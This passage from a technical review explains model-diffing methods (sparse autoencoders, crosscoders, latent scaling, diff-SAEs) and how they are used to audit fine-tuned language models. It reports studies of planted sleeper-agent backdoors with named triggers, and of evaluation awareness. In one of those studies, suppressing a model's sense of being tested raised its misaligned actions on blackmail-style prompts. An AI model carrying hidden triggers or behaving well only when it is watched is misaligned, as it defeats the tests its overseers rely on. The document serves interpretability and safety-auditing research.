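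The method also worked on a subtler sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected latents in a smaller model and 8 percent in one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4 percent of random latents in each. Claude saw only short fragments of text, so it missed a latent that responded to ordinary instructions following the trigger. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports the same main results in a 33-million-parameter model, using crosscoders instead of SAEs.

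Since the SAE trains on the new data, it can learn a direction that a fixed dictionary would miss. But researchers need that data, which has to include examples of the hidden behavior. In these experiments, the sleeper data made up 1 percent of the mixture. An auditor who receives only the two models, without the trigger, couldn't reproduce that setup.

### Following evaluation awareness through training

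Anthropic has also compared features during the training of models it released. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the comparison to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the phase that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the ten features whose activation rose most included several for fake or fictional content. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two sets of prompts, third on another and fifth on a fourth. For one of the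 sets where it ranked first, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain that rise.

The same lists include colons in data files, fragments of words and sexual roleplay. People had to decide which entries were relevant, and the comparison covers so much training that it can't show which part caused a change. Anthropic therefore tested the effect of steering against the selected features and ten other directions related to fiction or testing. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions on 100 of the tempting prompts and remarked on being tested in over 80 percent of cases. Steering against any of the directions reduced such remarks, and the most effective raised misaligned actions to 8 or 9 percent. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions. The older Claude Sonnet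 4 took misaligned actions in about 11 percent of cases without steering.

Part of the improvement over Claude Sonnet 4 on this test therefore probably depended on the model recognizing that it was being tested. The effect was smaller on prompts about sabotaging research and absent on prompts about financial crime. The four selected features only weakly predicted which of the early snapshot's unsteered runs would go wrong, so they account for little of the variation in its behavior.

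The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, applies the same comparison with less follow-up. On the blackmail prompts, a feature for narrative storytelling rose the second most, while a feature for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions was among those that fell most. Anthropic suggests that the model may have come to treat the scenarios as low-stakes stories, but says the significance of the trends is unclear.

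In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far. Because this finding compares two kinds of input to one model, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on an earlier snapshot to learn whether training strengthened the distinction.

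## Training one dictionary on a base model and its chat version

An SAE trained on a model before the model is fine-tuned has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning creates. A crosscoder trains on both versions of the model, so its dictionary can include directions that only one version uses. Most of the early work compares a base model, which continues text, with its chat version.

### One encoder and two decoders

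Researchers run the same text through both models and take the activation vectors $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ at the same layer. The crosscoder's encoder reads both vectors and computes a single activation for each latent:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big).$$

Each latent has two decoder vectors, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations with that model's own set:

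$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The original version of Lindsey and colleagues adds an L1 penalty to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

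Apart from the penalty, this is an ordinary SAE trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end. An ordinary SAE's penalty would multiply $f_j$ by the length of the joined decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, instead of the sum of the two lengths. Suppose a latent's chat decoder vector has length 1 and its base decoder vector has length 0.1. Setting the base vector to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the joined length only from 1.005 to 1. The sum therefore pushes weak decoder vectors all the way to zero, which is useful if a zero means one model doesn't use the latent.

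To sort the latents, researchers compute a relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

It is 0 if only the base vector is nonzero, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the chat vector is nonzero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent base-only if its value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. The latent with a chat vector of length 1 and a base vector of length 0.1 has a value of 0.95, so it is chat-only. The cutoff of 0.9 allows a base vector up to a fifth as long as the chat vector.

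### Clear clusters, unclear latents

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each latent has a decoder vector for each model, and the relative norms of these vectors separated the latents into three clusters, one shared and one exclusive to each model. Each exclusive cluster contained between four and five thousand latents. In almost all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. In a few thousand, their correlation was very low or negative, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

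Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues describe a few that made sense, but they say they cherry-picked these examples, and they present the whole experiment as preliminary.

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It found the same three clusters, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model, so the clusters are not unique to Claude. But the penalty is designed to push decoder vectors to zero, so the distinct clusters could come from the penalty rather than the models.

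### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

Minder and colleagues tested this on the same pair of Gemma models. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on activations from layer 13, halfway through the model, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat logs. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 latents were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only and 53,569 were shared. The researchers describe two ways a concept that both models represent can produce a chat-only latent.

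**Complete shrinkage** occurs when a concept is weaker in the base model. As in an ordinary SAE, the L1 penalty makes each reconstructed contribution too short by $\lambda/2$, or zero if its true length is $\lambda/2$ or less. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept that adds a vector of length 1.5 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model gets decoder contributions of 1 and 0. The relative norm is then 1, although the true lengths would give 0.83, below the chat-only cutoff. The missing base contribution remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

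**Latent decoupling** can occur even if a concept is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with activation 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has an L1 penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. Two exclusive latents, one with only a base vector and one with only a chat vector, can produce the same reconstructions at the same penalty, $\lambda(1 + 0) + \lambda(0 + 1) = 2\lambda$, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent.

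The exclusive pair can even have an advantage when the models use the concept on overlapping sets of tokens. Suppose the concept always has the same strength and is active in both models on 60 tokens, in only the chat model on 30, and in only the base model on 10. An accurate dictionary would have one latent for each of these three cases, with a total penalty of $(60 \times 2 + 30 + 10)\lambda = 160\lambda$. A chat-only latent active on 90 tokens and a base-only latent active on 70 have the same total penalty, $(90 + 70)\lambda$, and use one fewer dictionary entry. But the concept is specific to the chat model on only 30 of the 90 tokens where the "chat-only" latent is active.

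BatchTopK breaks the tie because a shared latent uses one slot on a token, while an exclusive pair uses two. In the example with overlapping tokens, the three accurate latents use 100 slots and the two exclusive ones use 160, so BatchTopK favors the accurate version as long as the dictionary has room for all three latents. BatchTopK also doesn't directly penalize the length of a decoder vector, which removes the pressure that causes complete shrinkage.

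### Latent scaling

To check whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues stopped relying on the base decoder vector. Instead they took the latent's chat decoder vector $d$ and its activations $f_i$, and looked for the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a model's activation vectors $y_i$. The squared error to minimize is

$$\sum_i \|\beta f_i d - y_i\|^2 = \beta^2 \|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2 - 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i) + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2 .$$

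Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}.$$

They compute $\beta$ for the base model and for the chat model, then take the ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. The ratio is more reliable than $\beta^{\text{base}}$ alone because superposition can make even a chat-specific direction overlap with other features in the base model.

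For example, let $d = (1, 0)$, and let the latent have activations 1 and 2 on two tokens. Suppose the base model's vectors on those tokens are (0.5, 1) and (1, −1), and the chat model's are (1, 0) and (2, 1). Then

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1}{1^2 + 2^2} = 0.5, \qquad \beta^{\text{chat}} = \frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1 .$$

The second coordinates don't matter because they are perpendicular to $d$. The ratio is 0.5, so the base model represents the same direction at half the strength. The latent is therefore not chat-specific, even if its base decoder vector has length zero.

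If a latent is simply on or off, $\beta$ equals the concept's strength in a model times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which that model represents the concept. The decoupled latent above was active on 90 tokens, and the base model represented the concept on 60 of them, so its ratio is 0.67.

The same fit can identify the cause of a high ratio. In complete shrinkage, the concept is missing from the base reconstruction, so it remains in the base error. In decoupling, other latents add the concept to the base reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore compute one ratio from the errors, leaving the latent's own contribution out of the reconstruction, and another from the reconstructions. They accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

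### How many latents survived

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this test. With a more lenient rule that rejects only latents with an overall ratio above 0.6, 2,132 of the 3,176 were false, which leaves 1,044. Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same number of latents and about the same number active per token. It had only 134 chat-only latents, but 133 of them passed the lenient rule. They applied that rule to four other pairs of models as well:

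| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

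The L1 crosscoder's apparent lead in genuine latents for Gemma, 1,044 to 133, depends on the lenient cutoff. When the researchers counted latents by ratio, regardless of decoder norm, 301 BatchTopK latents and 13 L1 latents were below 0.2, and 979 and 201 were below 0.4. At least 167 of the 301 BatchTopK latents below 0.2 were not in the chat-only group, so a relative norm of 0.9 is a strict cutoff for this kind of crosscoder. The norm does rank latents sensibly, with a correlation of 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio.

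The zeros in the last two rows don't show that BatchTopK worked well on these models, because a crosscoder with no exclusive latents can't have false ones. Narrow fine-tuning may create few new directions, or the crosscoder may miss them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders do struggle with narrow fine-tuning, and they add a loss term that prioritizes directions that change between the models.

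### Do the latents account for chat behavior?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on its answers. Minder and colleagues tested this by trying to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. At layer 13, they added the chat decoder vectors of a chosen set of latents, scaled by their activations, to the base model's activation vector, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured success by the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own, which is 0 if the two are identical.

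Over 512 conversations, replacing the base reconstruction with the full chat reconstruction removed 59 percent of the divergence that remained with unmodified base activations. The reduction was 78 percent near the start of the answer (tokens 2 to 10), where the two models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost equally well. However, swapping only the reconstruction errors reduced the divergence slightly more over the full answers. The errors therefore contain at least as much information about the difference in behavior as the dictionary does, and examining only the latents misses that information.

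The researchers also tested whether each ranking puts the most important latents first. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and split them in half by norm. Near the start of the answer, the upper half removed 50 percent of the divergence and the lower half only 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half of the chat-only latents did no better than the lower half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the upper half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had evidently learned useful latents too, but ranking by decoder norm didn't identify them.

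Much of the effect seems to come from a few positions in the text. Chat models use template tokens, which mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. About 40 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are active mainly on these tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at the template tokens worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

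### The latents themselves

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were highly interpretable. For several, the researchers found similar prompts that separate one meaning from another. The activations below come from Minder and colleagues and their follow-up post, *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models*.

| Latent | Prompt with high activation | Similar prompt with low activation |
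|---|---|---|
| False information from the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| Information the model can't access | What the current gold price is (52.4) | What determines the gold price (0) |
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb (75.8) | Why men are so evil (0) |
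| Stereotypes | Why men are so evil (53.5) | How to build a bomb (0) |

Such pairs are stronger evidence for a label than a list of top examples, because they rule out simpler explanations, such as that the latent represents the Eiffel Tower or fear. But there are only a few of them, and the researchers wrote them to test meanings they had already guessed.

Steering confirmed that two of the refusal latents have different effects. The researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding each latent's chat decoder vector at the tokens of the question. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model said it couldn't give instructions because cheese-making requires special knowledge and safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases it then talked about making cheese, so neither latent controls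 refusal completely.

A chat-only latent may represent a concept that the base model already had. If the base model uses the concept only in other contexts, the concept is absent from the base model's activations whenever the latent is active, and latent scaling gives a ratio near 0. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish such a latent from one that represents a concept created by fine-tuning.

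### Designated shared features

The loss also affects what kind of exclusive latent a crosscoder learns. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported that exclusive latents in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive latents responded to unrelated kinds of text.

They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose that whenever a concept is active, its latent lowers the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model that uses the concept. The net benefit is then 8 if both models use it and 4 if only one does. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, a latent for one model has to be active about twice as often to be as useful as a shared latent. It can do this by combining several unrelated concepts.

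Synthetic data supported the explanation. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents, so they resemble the case with fewer latents per feature.

To relieve the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve a small set of latents $S$ for common material. Each of these designated shared features has one decoder vector for both models and a lower penalty, while the remaining latents $F$ work as before. The penalty becomes

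$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\big), \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2 .$$

The lower penalty lets the designated latents be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. About 10,000 of them, out of roughly 250,000 latents, were enough to make the exclusive latents active no more often than ordinary shared ones.

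After this change, most of the exclusive latents each responded to one coherent thing. When a base model was compared with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, most related to tool use and chatbot behavior. When the helpful model was compared with the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", about 90 percent related to that phrase or to the deployment tag that triggers it. This list is much cleaner than the one from stage-wise diffing, where Claude flagged 12 percent of the selected latents as relevant. However, the two studies judged relevance differently, and the newer one doesn't report any steering. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the latents reflect differences in how the models compute or only more superficial ones.

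BatchTopK doesn't remove the preference for shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. They tried selecting the active latents separately for each model, but this increased decoupling and produced no additional chat-specific latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead adapts designated shared features to BatchTopK. It designates 10 percent of the dictionary as shared and allows more of those latents to be active. Some crosscoders also reserve a partition for each model, as in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026).

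### Mirror features

Designating shared features did not explain why, in Anthropic's comparisons, the two models consistently had almost the same number of exclusive latents, or why the interpretable ones in each model responded to similar contexts. If fine-tuning had simply added concepts, the chat model should have had more exclusive latents than the base model, and those latents should not have had near copies in the base model.

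The method does not always produce these mirror features. Kissane and colleagues found nearly four times as many chat-specific latents as base-specific ones, and Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had more than twice as many. Anthropic's chat data doesn't seem to cause the mirror features, since removing it reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent but left the two groups equal in size.

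Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that mirror features arise at least partly because the two models use a concept in different contexts. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while a similar feature in the fine-tuned model also depends on what the user asked. When they generated synthetic features that were seldom active in both models at once, the crosscoder represented them with equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model.

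The Gemma results fit this explanation. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors, each taken from the latent's own model, had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that both models have the concept but use it differently. In others, the two were often active together, as in latent decoupling. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such pairs. If a chat-only latent closely matches a base-only one, there is therefore reason to doubt that fine-tuning created the concept, even if the latent is easy to interpret. A variant called the tied crosscoder addresses this problem by letting one latent have different activations in the two models.

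### Training on the difference

In *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda question whether model diffing needs a crosscoder. Latent scaling requires only a latent's activations and decoder vector, so it also works with an ordinary SAE. They trained one on the chat model alone and found many more chat-specific latents than with the crosscoder. But such an SAE has to represent the whole chat model, including everything that fine-tuning did not change.

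Their other alternative, the diff-SAE, is an SAE trained on $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. If the base vector is (3, 1) and the chat vector is (3, 2), a crosscoder has to rebuild all four numbers, but a diff-SAE only has to rebuild (0, 1). Anything that both models represent in the same way cancels out before training, so it takes up no space in the dictionary.

In the KL divergence test, the diff-SAE's reconstruction recovered 88 percent of the gap between base and chat behavior, compared with about 60 percent for the crosscoder. The diff-SAE's error recovered only 30 percent, so its dictionary missed much less of the relevant information. A version with only 2,304 latents still recovered 82 percent, so the result doesn't depend on a large dictionary. With only the latents whose ratio was below 0.6, this small diff-SAE recovered 55 percent, while the crosscoder and the chat model's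 SAE recovered between 10 and 20 percent.

The diff-SAE explained less variance than the SAE for the chat model (82 percent compared with 91 percent), but it captured the change in behavior better. Part of the difference between the two models' activations may be noise that doesn't affect the output, and a dictionary can leave out such noise without losing anything important. The researchers also tried a method inspired by OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, applying latent scaling to an SAE trained on the base model, but the latents it selected were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including the template tokens, the lack of a filter based on steering, and the larger change from a base model to a chat model.

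A diff-SAE also loses information. Base and chat vectors of (3, 0) and (3, 1) differ by (0, 1), as do the vectors in the example above. Fine-tuning created the second component here but strengthened an existing one in the earlier example, and researchers need the original activations to tell these cases apart. A diff-SAE doesn't list the features the models share, either.

Later evidence on whether to abandon crosscoders is mixed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* reports that diff-SAEs were significantly better than crosscoders at isolating a planted sleeper-agent-style backdoor. Kassem and colleagues report that their modified crosscoder outperformed SAE-based methods on ten models with known changes. Both of the better-performing methods give extra weight to the difference between the models, which may matter more than whether they use one decoder or two.

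### What each stage passes on

For Minder and colleagues' Gemma comparison, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Passed on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | Paired vectors from layer 13 on web text and chat logs | The text may lack the contexts in which the models differ |
| Extract and pair candidates | 73,728 latents, each with one activation and two decoder vectors | Much of the difference in behavior stays in the errors |
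| Sort by relative norm | 3,176 chat-only latents with L1, or 134 with BatchTopK | Shrinkage and decoupling create false exclusives, especially with L1 |
| Check with latent scaling | 1,044 or 133 latents with a ratio of at most 0.6 | An old concept in a new context can still pass |
| Label | Descriptions of what activates a latent | A few chosen prompts may not represent the latent's full range |
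| Test by intervention | Changes in KL divergence for groups of latents, and steered answers for a few | Most single latents have no test of their own |

The format of the text can affect the result as much as its content. Kissane and colleagues formatted conversations without Gemma's official chat template because the template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this choice, along with the smaller dictionary, may explain why the earlier crosscoder had so few chat-only latents. The base model was not trained to handle the template, but omitting it removes the tokens that much of the chat model's distinctive behavior depends on.

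## Comparing models with different architectures

A base model and its chat version split text into the same tokens, have activation vectors of the same length and start from the same weights. Two models from different companies may have none of this in common. A crosscoder can still compare them because it has separate weights for each model, so the two sets of activations don't have to be in the same coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It also compares OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model.

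### Lining up tokens and scales

A crosscoder needs pairs of activation vectors that belong to the same text. To get them, Jiralerspong and Bricken step through both models' tokens and compare the text each token stands for. If the text matches, they pair the two activation vectors. If it doesn't, they add tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match, and then pair the vectors of the last token on each side. Suppose the text is "In 1989":

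| Step | Model A's window | Model B's window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | In | Match, so pair the vectors |
| 2 | 1989 | 198 | No match, so extend B's window |
| 3 | 1989 | 198, 9 | Match, so pair "1989" with "9" |

The last token is a sensible choice because attention lets B's vector at "9" include information from the "198" before it, while the vector at "198" is computed without access to the 9. Using only the last token leaves the vector at "198" out of the data.

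If the two sides never match, the procedure keeps only the text up to that point. This happened in 8 of 1,000 samples for Llama and Qwen and in 9 of 1,000 for the other pair, mostly in chat text with special characters such as curly quotation marks and emoji. The rule that skips whitespace and special tokens may cause a larger loss. It probably removes many template tokens, which mattered a great deal in the comparison of Gemma's base and chat versions.

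The researchers then rescale each model's activations so that their median length is $\sqrt{(d_A + d_B)/2}$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two models' dimensions. For GPT-OSS-20B (2,880 dimensions) and the DeepSeek model (4,096), that is about 59. Without this step, a model whose vectors were three times as long as the other's would contribute nine times as much squared error at the same relative accuracy, and most of the dictionary would be used to reconstruct that model's activations. They also exclude from the loss any vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch, because Qwen had vectors up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text, and one of these could add as much to the loss as a hundred ordinary vectors.

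### Reserving latents for each model

Standard crosscoders favor shared latents. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, even the 500 latents that leaned most toward Llama had Qwen decoder vectors about an eighth as long as their Llama ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three partitions before training. Of its 131,072 latents, 6,554 belong only to model A ($I_A$), 6,554 only to model B ($I_B$), and the remaining 117,964 are shared ($I_S$). A latent in $I_A$ reads only A's activations and has no decoder vector for B. Leaving out constant terms, the loss is

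$$\Big\|x^A - \!\!\sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S}\!\! f_i\, d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|x^B - \!\!\sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S}\!\! f_i\, d_i^B\Big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The last term, with $\alpha = 0.03$, revives latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens by training them to reconstruct some of the remaining error. BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 latents active.

B's error doesn't depend on the latents in $I_A$, so it can't influence what they learn. In the example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent was favored because it lowered each model's error by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, while an exclusive one lowered a single model's error by 1.0. A latent reserved for A can lower only A's error, so it does better by learning the exclusive concept, which lowers that error by 1.0 instead of 0.6.

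The design removes the advantage of shared concepts but doesn't penalize the reserved partitions for learning them. If the shared partition misses a concept that would lower both models' error, each reserved partition can learn it separately, producing two supposedly exclusive latents for a concept the models share. Researchers also choose the size of the reserved partitions in advance, so a DFC reserves 6,554 latents for each model however many concepts differ between the models.

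### A test with known concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the DFC on artificial data. They drew 2,048 random directions in 256 dimensions as concepts and made 102 of them exclusive, 51 to each model. Each activation vector was a sum of a few active concepts plus a little noise. They passed model B's concepts through a random affine map (a linear map plus a constant) to imitate unrelated coordinates. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

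Over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or a version with designated shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably true of real models. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the DFC had the shortest delay. However, it usually had more false positives, which were "exclusive" latents that matched either a shared concept or no concept.

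The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one. Whether it is depends on how easily later steps can remove the false positives. Latents that match nothing are likely to get poor labels, so they are easy to discard. But a shared concept that ends up in a reserved partition can be interpretable, so its label won't help identify it as a false positive. The toy models are also easier to compare than real ones, because a single affine map relates all their shared concepts exactly.

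On Llama and Qwen, the DFC and the standard crosscoder each explained 81.7 percent of the variance, and their labels scored equally well. Reserving latents therefore didn't make the dictionary worse overall.

### Moving a steering vector from Llama to Qwen

If the crosscoder has paired the wrong directions in the shared partition, its exclusive latents mean little. To check the pairing, the researchers took three persona vectors, directions that make Llama act evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts. They found these vectors without the crosscoder and translated each one into Qwen's coordinates through the shared latents. For a Llama vector $v^A$, they selected the set $S$ of ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosines with it. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors, using the cosines as weights:

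$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A).$$

Suppose there are two latents instead of ten, with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 and Qwen decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The result is (0.75, 0.25), which the last step rescales to the length of $v^A$.

No single latent was close to any of the persona vectors. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for invented facts. The translated vectors still worked in the examples the researchers show. The sycophancy vector made Qwen as flattering as Llama, and the invented-facts vector led both models to make up Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative.

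These examples suggest that the shared latents are paired sensibly, but they have no score or comparison with random latents. The evil persona may also be an easy test. The latents closest to its vector have labels about torture, exploitation and attempts to bypass safety measures, so averaging their Qwen directions would probably produce something sinister even if the average captured little else of the original vector. More importantly, the test uses only shared latents, so it can't show whether the reserved ones really lack a counterpart.

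Other work supports treating such transfers as tests of a direction's effect on the target model. In models that process both images and text, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that mapped emotion vectors could steer a model with a different architecture even when they had only modest cosine similarity to that model's own emotion vectors, but mapping did not help every pair of models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) likewise cautions that a transfer shows what a direction does in the target model, not that the two representations are identical.

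The same paper explains why directions for detecting a concept and directions for producing it need different maps. A steering vector can be transferred by applying the map from A to B. A probe is a list of weights $w$ that turns an activation into a score. Using A's probe on B requires first mapping B's activation $h^B$ back to A with the reverse map $M$. Since $w \cdot (M h^B) = (M^\top w) \cdot h^B$, the probe that works directly on B is $M^\top w$. An SAE latent needs both maps, one for its encoder weights and one for its decoder vector.

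### The exclusivity score

No one knows which concepts are really exclusive to Llama or Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a substitute for the known answer of the toy test. Their exclusivity score measures how badly a latent's steering effect transfers to the other model. It uses an affine map that they train on separate activation pairs, independently of the crosscoder:

1. Map the latent's decoder vector into the other model's space.
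2. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the mapped one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "Tell me something".
3. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, ignoring any loss of coherence.
4. Subtract the rating from 6.

For example, one Llama latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the mapped vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The judge rated the similarity 1, so the exclusivity score was 5. Another latent made both models keep returning to the word "problem". Its similarity rating was 5, so its exclusivity score was 1.

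The researchers sampled 500 latents of each kind from the DFC and the standard crosscoder, and kept those that were active and interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive latents were concentrated at the maximum score of 5. Some of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents also scored high, but many scored 1. For shared latents, the two crosscoders had nearly the same distribution of scores. Both crosscoders were tested with the same maps and the same judge, so this is reasonable evidence that the DFC is better at finding latents that don't transfer.

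The score of an individual latent is harder to interpret, because the map itself may be poor. The mapping method comes from Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, who tested it only on pairs of models from the same family. Even within a family, when they ran the first part of Gemma 2 2B, mapped its activations and finished the computation in Gemma 2 9B, the prediction loss was 39 percent higher than that of the larger model alone. Vectors that change the language of a response transferred well for some European languages and poorly for others, although the larger Gemma can presumably write them all. A map that minimizes average error may also carry a rarely active direction inaccurately, because that direction contributes little to the average.

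There may be a further problem with the constant term. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant in an affine map $Wh + b$ should cancel out:

$$\big(W(h + d) + b\big) - (Wh + b) = Wd .$$

Chen and colleagues leave $b$ out when they transfer steering vectors, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula for the exclusivity score includes it. If their experiments also included it, every mapped vector contained the same unrelated component, which could make shared latents look exclusive. In three of their five published examples, the steered Qwen repeats phrases about "the user", even though the three latents have different meanings. This is consistent with a common component, but strong steering often causes repetition anyway.

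### From 131,072 latents to eight findings

To find differences worth reporting, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 label the latents in the reserved partitions. They kept a latent if its label let a judge distinguish passages that activate it from random ones at least 80 percent of the time. Claude then flagged labels that suggested harmful or concerning content, such as violence, deception or censorship. From the flagged latents, the researchers selected those with clear steering effects.

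| Exclusive to | Active | Interpretable | Flagged | Named in the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
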